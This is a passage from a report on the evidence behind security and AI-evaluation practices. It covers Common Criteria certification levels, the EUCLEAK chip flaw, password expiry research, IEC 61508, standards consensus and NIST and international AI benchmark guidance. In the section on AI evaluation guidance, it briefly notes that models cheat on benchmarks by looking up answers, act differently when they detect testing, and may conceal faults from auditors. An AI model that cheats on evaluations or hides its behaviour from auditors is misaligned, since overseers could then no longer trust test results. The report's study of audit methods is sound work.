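| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design, the company's own test results | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing, security of the development site | 2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design, source code checked by sample | 3 |
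| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design written in a structured notation | 4 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Full mapping from design to code, mathematical model of the security policy | 5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical proof about the design, laboratory repeats all the company's tests | 5 |

A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the company added at least one requirement from outside the package. Smart card makers often combine a middle EAL with the top level of vulnerability analysis.

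On the vulnerability scale, evaluators at level 1 search public sources for known weaknesses and test the likely ones. From level 2 they also analyse the product for unpublished weaknesses, and they work more systematically at each higher level. The assumed attacker also gets stronger, from "basic" at levels 1 and 2 to "high" at level 5. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The product passes if they find no weakness that an attacker of the chosen strength could exploit.

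This scale comes closer than the EALs to describing the product itself, because it refers to the attackers the product should withstand. But a pass means only that a search of a certain depth found nothing. Neither scale includes a sensitivity, so a buyer cannot tell how many exploitable weaknesses a level 5 search usually misses. Janovsky and colleagues cite work showing that even the high levels require formal verification only of the specification, not of the code that runs.

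The standard has been revised, but the 2022 edition keeps the seven levels. Since 30 June 2024, national bodies have accepted new evaluations under the older version 3.1 only if the product conforms exactly to a protection profile. *CC 2022 Transition* (atsec, 2024) gives 31 December 2026 as the end of that exception.

The European Union has changed more. Its certification scheme for Common Criteria, the EUCC, began to apply in February 2025 and replaces the member states' separate schemes. An EUCC certificate has one of two assurance levels, which depend on the vulnerability analysis instead of the EAL. Products at AVA_VAN 1 or 2 count as "substantial", and those at 3, 4 or 5 as "high". This gives the search for weaknesses more weight than the amount of design paperwork. After certification, companies must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse their impact and report to the body that issued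 the certificate. Certificates normally last no more than five years. The EUCC levels still describe the depth of a search, as do the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Whether higher levels mean fewer flaws

Janovsky and colleagues tested whether more deeply examined products are more secure. They collected the records of 5,356 certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) and wrote software to link them to the National Vulnerability Database, a public American catalogue of known security flaws. The software compared each certified product's name, maker and version with the products listed in the catalogue. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

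The software found a catalogue entry for 684 of the certified products and at least one known flaw in 362. That is 7% of all certificates but 53% of the products it could match. The 7% figure underestimates how many certified products have flaws, because the method cannot find flaws in products it fails to match. The 53% figure is probably too high, because products often enter the catalogue only when someone reports a flaw in them. About 41% of the flaws were public before the product received its certificate. The laboratories may not have missed all of these, since a company could have repaired the flaw in the version it submitted. The types of flaw were much the same as in open-source software. Buffer overflows, an old kind of programming error, were the most frequent.

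The researchers then compared each product's EAL with the number and average severity of the flaws that became public while its certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if a higher level always goes with fewer or milder flaws and 0 if there is no relation.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
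| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products certified at higher levels had about as many known flaws as the rest. The correlation of −0.02 was not statistically significant, and the correlations for individual requirements were tiny even where they were significant. Flaws in products with higher levels did tend to be milder, with a correlation of −0.28 between level and severity. Janovsky and colleagues call these relationships with severity strong, which seems overstated. Squaring −0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in level account for about 8% of the variation in severity when both are ranked.

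Even this 8% may not be due to the evaluations. Simple devices reach high levels more easily than operating systems do, and they may also have milder flaws for reasons unrelated to evaluation. The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people have looked, and researchers spend more time on popular products. In the last row of the table, companies with better procedures for handling flaws have slightly more of them on record, perhaps because they report more.

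The comparison's biggest gap is smart cards, which Janovsky and colleagues left out because card makers seldom report flaws to the catalogue. In the whole collection, the software found only two distinct flaws in smart cards, affecting 23 certificates. Smart cards account for many of the highest-level certificates, so the study provides little evidence about the levels where the examination is deepest.

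The study also omits flaws that laboratories found and companies repaired before certification, because the laboratories keep their methods and results confidential. Finding and repairing these flaws is the main benefit of an evaluation, so the data could look the same whether evaluations prevented a great deal of harm or almost none. To find out, someone would have to give laboratories products with planted faults, or compare similar products that had and had not gone through evaluation. By this reference's definitions, the claim that higher levels mean milder flaws is partially supported, and the claim that they mean fewer flaws has no support from this study.

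### A flaw that passed about 80 evaluations

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published a flaw he named EUCLEAK in security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The chips store secret keys that people use to log in or sign documents. While creating a signature, a chip gave off faint physical traces of a secret value. Someone who got hold of the device could measure these traces, recover the key and copy the device. *EUCLEAK*, Roche's set of conference slides, includes a description of one affected chip family in which Infineon promises support for certification up to EAL6+.

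The flaw had been in Infineon's software for 14 years and went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rates its severity at 4.9 out of 10 for one product and says that an attacker needs physical possession, specialised equipment and advanced expertise. However, the top level of vulnerability analysis is supposed to cover attackers with such expertise and equipment.

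If each evaluation had independently had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. Even with a 3.7% chance per evaluation, the chance of 80 misses would be only about 5%. So either each evaluation had very little chance of finding this flaw, or the evaluations were not independent.

The 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK were certainly not independent, and may have amounted to far fewer separate searches. Evaluators of a finished card normally rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside it, so an error in the first evaluation carries over to later ones. Janovsky and colleagues traced such links for ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon's software that became public in 2017 and affected Estonian identity cards. Using their own software, they tied 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to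 those 16.

EUCLEAK cannot provide a general error rate, because it is a single case, famous because laboratories missed it, and nobody outside them has a list of the similar flaws they caught. It does show that a certificate needs a way to lapse. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that several products certified by the BSI had to be certified again because they met the criteria only with updated software.

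Companies can handle smaller changes through a maintenance update, without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates to products with known flaws. One update fixed three flaws that were already public before the product was first certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. In several others, a flaw was dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, with the reasons given only in a confidential document.

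### Forced password changes, from guess to ban

Security experts have also given advice about single practices, and some of it was later tested. For decades, many organisations made their staff change passwords every few months. The practice goes back at least to a 1985 guideline from the US Department of Defense. It spread after 2003, when Bill Burr, a manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote a short guide to passwords. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, reports that the guide recommended mixing character types and changing passwords every 90 days.

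Burr looked for data to base his advice on and found none, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, and he was under time pressure. Gizmodo adds that he relied mostly on a white paper from the 1980s. In 2017 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of what he had done.

In the 2006 edition of its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, NIST acknowledged that there was little data on the passwords people choose. It estimated their strength from experiments in which people guessed the next letter of an English text, counting 4 bits for the first character, 2 bits for each of the next seven, and a bonus of 6 bits for a rule that requires capitals and symbols. An eight-character password under such a rule scores 24 bits, equivalent to a random choice among about 17 million passwords. Many organisations adopted the rules even though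 NIST called its method a "very rough rule of thumb" and predicted that people would satisfy rules about symbols in the most obvious way.

Forced password changes give an attacker fewer guesses at each password, but they barely reduce the chance that the attacker guesses one over a year. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) explains that federal rules at the time limited the chance of an attacker guessing a password during its lifetime to 1 in 1,024 at the lowest security level and 1 in 16,384 at the next. An attacker who can make ten guesses a day gets 3,650 guesses at a password that lasts a year and only 900 at one that lasts 90 days, but the total over the year is about 3,650 either way. The better argument for forced changes is that they lock out an attacker who already has the old password, though this works only if the new password is hard to guess from the old one.

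There was already reason to doubt this. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) drew on 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews. Half the questionnaire respondents said they linked their passwords through a common element. *Guide to Enterprise Password Management* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2009), a NIST draft, called expiry "beneficial in some cases but ineffective in others". For example, an attacker who records keystrokes will record the new password too. NIST never completed the draft and retired it in 2016.

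Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, made the first large measurement. Their university required a new password every three months for the account staff and students used for email, payroll and other services. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol, and nobody could reuse one within a year. The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, without the users' names. They unscrambled about 61% of these, which gave 7,752 accounts with a known password and at least one later password to test.

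They then simulated an attacker who knows an old password and wants to find a later one. Their program tried small edits, such as raising a digit by one, swapping one symbol for another or moving a block of characters. They used four-fifths of the accounts to determine which edits the program should try first, then ran it against the remaining fifth. They repeated this until every account had been tested, and averaged the results over at least ten rounds with different pairs of passwords.

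When the program could make unlimited guesses, it found the later password in 41% of accounts, and each success took less than three seconds on average. Unlimited guessing is realistic if, for example, the attacker has stolen a file that the new password protects. Guessing is harder on a website that locks an account after a few errors, but the program still broke into 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. The paper's main figure for such attacks is 17% of accounts, averaging fewer than five guesses per success. Among people who had already made a new password by editing an old one, the success rate with unlimited guesses was 63%.

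Stronger passwords did not consistently protect accounts better. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into five groups by average password strength, which they estimated with NIST's rule of thumb. The program succeeded on 54% of accounts in the weakest group, 22% in the next, and 40% to 44% in the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who had worked to invent a good password may have been reluctant to do it again.

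The program's 41% success rate could be too high or too low. The researchers could test only accounts for which they had cracked a password, and the owners of those accounts may have been more predictable than other users. If the program had failed on every account they left out, the rate would be about 31%. But the researchers tried only certain kinds of edit, so a more thorough attacker would do better. All the data came from one university. Because everyone there had to change passwords, the study could not show whether the rule made people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

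Forced changes still stopped this attack in most accounts. The case for dropping them depends on both evidence and a judgement about whether the annoyance and bad habits they cause outweigh that reduced benefit. Zhang and colleagues were suitably careful, writing that it might be appropriate to abandon expiry, perhaps in return for requiring much stronger passwords.

Official advice took several more years to change. The British government published new password guidance in 2015, according to Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London. NIST followed in June 2017 with *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, 2017), which says that organisations that check passwords "SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)". NIST uses "should not" for practices it discourages but does not prohibit, so an organisation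 could keep its 90-day rule and still conform. In a list of frequently asked questions, NIST explained the change by saying that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and that they often create the new password by changing the old one in a predictable way.

NIST published the next revision of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) in July 2025. Under its chapter on passwords, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically". "Shall not" marks a strict requirement, so an organisation that keeps a 90-day rule no longer conforms. Both versions require a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. The 2025 revision also strengthened the advice against rules about character types from "should not" to "shall not", and NIST replaced the old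 strength estimates with an approach based mainly on length.

The ban came 15 years after the first large measurement, and the old advice persisted after the first reversal. Hickford (2024) told NIST in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on the draft, that many security professionals still believed the agency recommended expiry.

"Should not" and "shall not" express how strongly NIST wants people to comply, like the strength of a recommendation in GRADE. Neither wording rates the certainty of the evidence, so a reader cannot tell from the stronger wording whether new studies appeared between 2017 and 2025. Under this reference's labels, forced password changes would have been heuristic in 2003. That label alone might not have stopped anyone from adopting them, but researchers could have seen from it that the rule needed a test. A heuristic audit step should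 therefore come with a note of what result would lead auditors to drop it, and a date by which someone should check for that result.

### What outcome data exist for security controls

Password expiry has been tested more directly than most security practices. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2023) found that no authority collects the evidence on security controls and ranks the controls by how well they work, so they reviewed the academic papers and industry reports that had measured the controls' effects.

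The most effective practice was consistently attack surface management, which means finding the systems that a company exposes to the internet and closing or securing those it doesn't need. Patch cadence, or how quickly a company installs security updates, consistently came second. Outsiders can partly observe both by scanning a company's systems over the internet, which makes them easier to study than staff training or the quality of incident plans. The ranking may therefore partly reflect what researchers can measure.

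Several studies in this field come from insurers and companies that sell security ratings. These companies have data that academics lack, such as records of which customers made a claim after an attack, but they also have products to sell. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, although Woods also works at the University of Edinburgh. Their ranking could still be right, but it would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the market found the same result.

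Confounding is a harder problem than commercial interest. Companies decide for themselves which controls to adopt, and those that expect to be attacked adopt more of them. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, show that simple comparisons can then produce spurious results in which more security seems to go with more harm. In an invented example, a control halves the risk of a breach for every company that uses it:

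| | Companies with the control | Breaches | Companies without it | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Unattractive targets | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the control raises the risk by almost half. To see that it works, the analyst must know which companies were attractive targets, and real data often lack a good measure of that. Under GRADE, most of this evidence would start at low certainty for the same reason. Comparisons of audited and unaudited AI developers will have the same problem, because the developers with the most dangerous models are likely to get the closest audits and may still have the most incidents.

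## Standards bodies: recommendation by expert agreement

When outcome data are missing or confounded, as they are for most security controls, organisations usually rely on expert agreement. Standards bodies reach it through a formal procedure. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, quotes the usual international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". An accompanying note adds that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. A document that has consensus and approval can therefore meet the definition without good evidence.

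### How ISO and IEC reach consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the world's technical standards, some of them jointly. Their members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. A working group of experts writes a draft, a committee of national bodies comments on it, and the experts revise it. All the member countries then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical reasons don't count.

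If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, the draft needs 23 votes in favour, so it can pass with seven countries opposed. Twenty votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the ten against would exceed the one-quarter limit. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points from any major group concerned, after an effort to reconcile opposing views.

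These rules make it hard for one company or country to force a text through. Objectors have to give technical reasons, but the people who propose a technique don't have to show that anyone has tested it. Outsiders may also find it hard to learn why a committee chose a technique. *Standards and Reform*, a 2015 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that committees work in confidence because their members include market rivals, and that small cliques write many of the standards, sometimes without the necessary expertise. This is one engineer's opinion, but confidential drafting makes such complaints hard to check.

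### The recommendation tables in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a standard for electronic systems that keep people safe, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million, and SIL 4 allows between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

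The software part of the standard contains tables of techniques with a mark for each level. "HR" means highly recommended, "R" recommended, "NR" not recommended, and a dash means no recommendation either way. These rows come from the 2010 edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing outputs against the specification | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that run every statement in the code | R | HR | HR | HR |
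| Tests that take every branch in the code | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests that show each condition in a decision can change the result | R | R | R | HR |
| Formal (mathematical) methods for specifying requirements | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for correcting faults | – | NR | NR | NR |

A developer who leaves out a highly recommended ("HR") technique, or uses one marked "not recommended", has to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement. The marks therefore resemble the strength of a recommendation in GRADE. They don't include a rating of certainty, so a reader can't tell whether an "HR" is based on twenty experiments or on a committee's experience.

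Another part of the standard describes each technique's aim and lists further reading, but it doesn't report what share of faults the technique finds. An annex to the software part comes closer to grading methods. It ranks techniques by how rigorously they can establish a property of the software, from tests based largely on judgement, to tests with objective criteria, to systematic reasoning such as a proof. This ranking is useful, but it describes the kind of argument a technique can support, and engineers can still make mistakes when they apply the technique. Some entries are also very broad. For example, "formal methods" can mean writing requirements in mathematical notation or proving that finished code satisfies them, and there is no reason to expect these to prevent the same number of failures.

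Nobody has measured how far each added technique moves software towards the failure rate for the next level, although the tables make it look as if each one does. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter, explains that engineers cannot assess software risk statistically at anything close to the level they need, so requirements mostly cover how people develop the software, even though its users care about the product.

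Committees that recommend techniques on judgement are responding to a real difficulty, because very low failure rates take too long to demonstrate by testing. If failures occur at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that there is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours of operation without such a failure, or roughly 34,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and any change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant. But individual techniques are easier to test than whole systems, because researchers can plant faults in a program and count how many each technique finds.

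### Attempts to test software standards

Researchers had raised this problem before IEC 61508 existed. Pfleeger, Fenton and Page (1994), in *Evaluating software engineering standards*, reported on SMARTIE, a project that developed a procedure for assessing standards objectively. More than 250 software engineering standards existed by then, and Pfleeger and colleagues asked how anyone knew which practices to standardise. They tried their procedure with companies to see whether it was practical, but this did not establish whether any particular standard improves software.

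An earlier result from the same group shows why such assessments are difficult. Fenton and Page (1993), in *Towards the evaluation of software engineering standards*, found that nobody could judge objectively whether a developer had complied with most of a standard's requirements. If researchers can't tell which developers followed a standard, they can't compare them with those who didn't. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, made objective assessment of compliance one of their conditions for an effective standard.

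Twenty years after SMARTIE, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on how to find out whether standards for safety-critical software work. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they describe relying on an untested standard as an experiment, because people build the software first and learn later whether it was safe. If no one decides in advance what data to collect, the experiment is also unplanned and unlikely to give a clear answer.

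Defenders of the standards point to aviation, which has used them for decades and has an excellent safety record. Graydon and Holloway reply that careful developers might both produce safe software and comply with standards, without the standards causing the safety. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Researchers also haven't measured the correlation between compliance and safety, which would be hard to do because accidents are rare, standards change and some assessors are lenient. A standard that worked for simple systems might also fail for more complex or autonomous ones.

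The workshop also found that people mean different things when they claim a standard works. The claim could be that:

- compliance limits how uncertain we should be about the software's safety or correctness
- developers make fewer of certain known mistakes, or catch more of them
- developers become more competent, or incompetent ones stay out of the market
- certifiers gain the power to demand improvements or to block unsafe systems.

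Under the last meaning, an audit standard could work even if its prescribed tests were poor, because good auditors could use their authority to insist on better ones. But a regulator would then be mistaken to rely on a clean result from a weak auditor. Limiting uncertainty is the relevant meaning for interpreting clean results, and Graydon and Holloway conclude that too little is known to say whether any standard works in that sense.

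Testing a standard the way doctors test a treatment would mean randomly assigning teams to work with or without it, giving them the same task and having outsiders count the faults. A standard is hard to define as a single treatment because developers can comply with it in many ways. Graydon and Holloway call these "recipes" and suggest that each recipe's effectiveness may matter as much as the standard's. They also expect difficulty recruiting suitable subjects and obtaining confidential records from companies. Students would be easier to recruit than experienced engineers, but results from students would be indirect evidence. The fuller record of the workshop, by Graydon and Holloway (2015), includes participants' presented positions as well as the discussion.

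Some participants proposed narrower studies. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) sketches experiments to test the claim that regulators need more competence when a standard sets goals than when it prescribes activities. Holloway and Johnson listed "fantasy" among the paper's keywords, which suggests they doubted anyone would run the experiments.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, accepted that nobody can judge these standards by counting failures, since good safety-critical software should have none. They proposed treating an assessment as grounds for assigning a probability that the software contains no faults. If that probability is 90%, the software has at least a 90% chance of never failing because of a fault, however long it runs. They planned to test this theory by experiment. An AI auditor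 couldn't borrow the approach directly, because "no faults" has a fairly clear meaning for a program with a written specification but a much less clear meaning for a large language model.

### Laboratories that have to validate their methods

ISO and IEC have also written a standard that requires evidence for methods, ISO/IEC 17025. It covers testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that measure lead in drinking water. Laboratories that invent a method, modify a standard method or use one outside its intended scope must validate it, which means showing that it is fit for its purpose. They must also record how they did so and what they found.

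The 2017 edition lists several ways to validate a method. A laboratory can measure reference materials with known values, vary the conditions to see whether the result changes, or compare its results with those of an established method or other laboratories. It can then report properties such as the method's bias, its detection limit and how much repeated measurements vary.

Guidance on medicines gives an idea of the detail involved. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper about bodies that could check AI developers, cites the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on validating analytical procedures. The guidance suggests, for example, checking a procedure's accuracy by testing three samples at each of three concentrations. The laboratory knows the true concentration of all nine samples, so it can calculate the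 error.

ISO/IEC 17025 still lets laboratories rely partly on consensus. A laboratory that uses a published standard method within its intended scope doesn't have to validate it again and only has to verify that its staff can perform it properly. This saves a lot of repeated work if the method's developers tested it well, but otherwise many laboratories can repeat the same error while complying with the standard.

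AI auditors have few equivalents of a sample with a known lead content. The closest is a model with a planted fault. Comparisons between laboratories are easier to arrange, and some data already exist. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 published test results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

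Those differences aren't all errors, because organisations may have used different prompts or settings. But often nobody can tell which are errors, because 96.5% of the records lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. A testing laboratory with results like these would have to find the source of the differences before relying on the method.

### Guidance for AI evaluations

In early 2026, NIST published an initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The voluntary practices cover defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered NIST findings from its researchers' work on how reliably AI agents perform. Such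 comments allow NIST to add tests to advice that began as judgement. In July 2026, a group of governments still cited the initial draft as the main basis for its own guidance.

That group is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation founded it in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before the July guidance, the members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they hadn't settled.

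*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically scored tests. Of the ten audit steps, it covers choosing tests, elicitation and scoring. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, or trials that measure how much a model helps people.

The table below covers 14 of its instructions, chosen to span the whole document. An instruction is marked "test" if it comes with a link to measurements or observed cases, "argument" if it comes with only a reason, and "nothing" if it has neither. A link to more detailed advice doesn't count as a test.

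| Instruction | Support given with it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the purpose before choosing tests | The purpose affects every later decision | Argument |
| Give a clear rationale for tasks and metrics | None | Nothing |
| Keep questions or answers private | Models may do better on questions they saw in training | Argument |
| Check automatic scoring against human judgements | None, though the guidance stresses its importance | Nothing |
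| Adjust prompts on different data from those used for the final result | Mixing them is a common and serious mistake | Argument |
| Use 70–80% of the items for adjusting prompts | None; a footnote calls this a rule of thumb | Nothing |
| Report how much reasoning the model could do | More reasoning generally raises scores; link to a British study of hacking tasks | Test |
| Run several trials of each item | Repetition reduces uncertainty | Argument |
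| Use established evaluation software | It reduces the risk of home-made errors | Argument |
| Begin with small runs | They catch errors before the evaluator spends much on computing | Argument |
| Turn off internet access unless it is essential | Models may look up the answers; link to a NIST paper on cheating | Test |
| Report signs that the model knows it is being tested | It may behave differently in real use | Argument |
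| Compare results with published scores | A provider may be running a degraded version of the model | Argument |
| Report standard errors or confidence intervals | None | Nothing |

Two instructions come with a test, eight with an argument and four with neither. The tests show that models with more room to reason score higher and that models sometimes cheat. These findings help identify problems, but neither shows how much more accurate an evaluation becomes when people follow the instruction.

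Some of the other twelve hardly need a test, because statistical theory explains why repeated trials reduce random error and why a result should come with a measure of uncertainty. Others rest on factual claims that researchers could check, such as whether evaluators who use established software make fewer mistakes than those who write their own.

The guidance may also have more support than the table shows. Its bibliography has 27 entries, including work on whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure and on the reliability of automatic scoring, but the text doesn't connect most of these entries to particular instructions. Citing each reference next to the advice it supports would be an easy fix, and would also show which advice has no reference.

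The network's guidance on automatic scoring is close to the approach in ISO/IEC 17025. An evaluator who uses one language model to grade another, or software to search transcripts for signs of cheating, has to compare a representative sample of the results with human judgements. This gives an error rate for the scoring tool on the material it is scoring. No comparable check exists for the evaluation as a whole, so a carefully scored test could still miss an ability that the evaluator failed to bring out.

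The network also left open which practices evaluators should drop when they can't afford them all. The UK's AI Security Institute listed this as an unsettled question in February 2026, and the July guidance still doesn't answer it. Further discussion alone is unlikely to settle it, because evaluators need to know how much error each practice removes and what it costs. Nobody has published the error figures for most of these practices.

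### The Evals Consensus study

Another group used the Delphi method to seek agreement. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. Participants answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Because they don't sit in one room, a famous or forceful person has less influence over the others than in an ordinary committee. Organisers usually decide in advance how much support an item needs to count as agreed, such as 75%.

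In the Evals Consensus study of 2026, 121 participants in four groups considered 32 practices for AI evaluation over two rounds, and 27 of the practices met the study's thresholds for agreement. Participants still disagreed about piloting (trying an evaluation on a small scale) and about checks before the main run. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter about the field, reports that the organisers also held a public consultation, and that individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting the resulting guidance. The guidance covers how to build, document, maintain, use and report evaluations.

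Despite the dispute over piloting, the network recommended small trial runs the following month without any sign of controversy. People may oppose requiring pilots because they doubt that pilots catch errors, or because they think pilots help but cost too much. Researchers could test whether pilots catch errors by putting known mistakes into the code of several evaluations, asking half the teams to pilot first, and counting how many mistakes reach the final results. The objection about cost would remain, but people could then weigh the cost against a measured benefit.

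The number of accepted practices also depends on the threshold for agreement. If 85 of 121 people supported a practice, just over 70%, the guidance would list it as agreed at a threshold of 70% but not at 75%, which would require six more supporters. Readers would learn more from the percentage of support for each practice, broken down by group, than from a list of those that passed.

### What agreement is evidence of

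Agreement among experts can be strong evidence if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. A large panel amplifies even a slight tendency towards truth or error. Suppose that 121 experts judge independently whether a practice works, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 99% of the time. If each expert has only a 40% chance, perhaps because a plausible theory misleads most of them, the majority will be right only about 1% of the time.

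Experts also seldom judge independently, because they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. If r is the average correlation between their errors, the average of n opinions is about as informative as this number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 121 experts and r = 0.3, the result is about 3.3. The real correlation for AI evaluators is unknown, but it is probably well above zero because the field is young and many evaluators have worked for the same few organisations. Dividing participants into groups with different backgrounds helps if the groups have different sources of knowledge.

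The best reason to trust expert agreement is that experts have often seen practices succeed and fail. A software engineer who skips a check may find out within hours that the program crashes, and learns from many such experiences. Auditors get much less feedback. If an audit misses a hidden fault, the auditors may never hear about it, so they can use a poor method for years and still believe it works. Their agreement is therefore better evidence about how to keep records or avoid common software errors than about how to find a fault that a model conceals.

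Experts supported forced password changes for decades before researchers measured how little protection they gave. *CREDES Criteria*, guidance on reporting Delphi studies, warns that consensus doesn't necessarily mean the answer is correct. It also treats stable disagreement as informative, and advises researchers with a conflict of interest to let someone independent coordinate the study.

For some purposes, however, agreement itself makes a practice useful. It matters little whether people write the day or the month first in a date, as long as they all do the same. Likewise, if evaluators agree on which settings to report, readers can compare results from different laboratories, whichever format the evaluators choose. A Delphi study can also show that practitioners understand a practice and are willing to follow it. This matters because auditors will ignore a good method if they find it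 unworkable.

Under the labels used here, a step supported only by expert agreement is heuristic, whether 60% or 95% of the experts agree. This applies to both the 27 practices that passed in the Evals Consensus study and the five that didn't, except any that someone has tested separately. Guidance writers could still strongly recommend some of the 27, for the same reasons that medical panels sometimes give strong advice on weak evidence.

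### Measuring what AI standards achieve

In January 2026, NIST published a report by Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, who found no formal or shared method for measuring how the development of standards affects innovation and trust. The report cites an earlier NIST plan, according to which few projects of the main international committee on AI standards dealt with measurement and none dealt with the effects of AI systems on society.

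Lane proposes that evaluators begin with a "theory of change", an account of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits, with something to measure at each stage. For a standard on AI audits, the first stages might be experts' time and a published document. Auditors would then have to change their procedures and find more faults, developers would have to repair those faults, and fewer people would come to harm. If the standard has no effect, evaluators can use the measurements to find which stage failed. For example, low adoption might mean that auditors hadn't heard of the standard or that they had tried it and found it unsuitable, and these problems need different solutions.

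Evaluators also need a comparison group that the standard didn't affect, measurements from before and after its introduction, and a way to separate its effects from other changes in AI over the same period. The last requirement may be the hardest to meet because models change so quickly. If an audit standard were introduced just before a new generation of models, reported faults could rise even if the standard had no effect on the auditors. Comparing auditors who adopted it with those who didn't, on the same models, would remove that problem, though early adopters may be more careful to begin with.

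Randomised trials of standards can be very expensive, as Lane acknowledges, but studies that use existing data can cost much less. The report gives an example from another context, in which a US task force on a proposed $2.6 billion programme of AI research resources recommended spending $5 million a year on outside evaluation. Over six years, that comes to a little over 1% of the total.

The main goals that Lane discusses include innovation and trust, but a standard could increase public trust without making AI systems any safer. More trust in audits is a benefit only if the audits deserve it, so evaluators of an audit standard should also measure how many planted faults auditors find.

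In July 2026 UK AISI wrote that, after a meeting in Seoul, the network's members would work on further guidance, particularly for tests of AI agents. To find out whether such guidance improves evaluations, someone has to measure how well evaluators do before they adopt it.

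## Forensic science: judging each method by its measured error rate

For decades, American courts let examiners testify that a fingerprint, bullet, hair or bite mark matched a suspect, although nobody had measured how often examiners were wrong. The examiners agreed that their methods worked. A 1984 FBI handbook called fingerprinting "infallible". A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the unit had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake.

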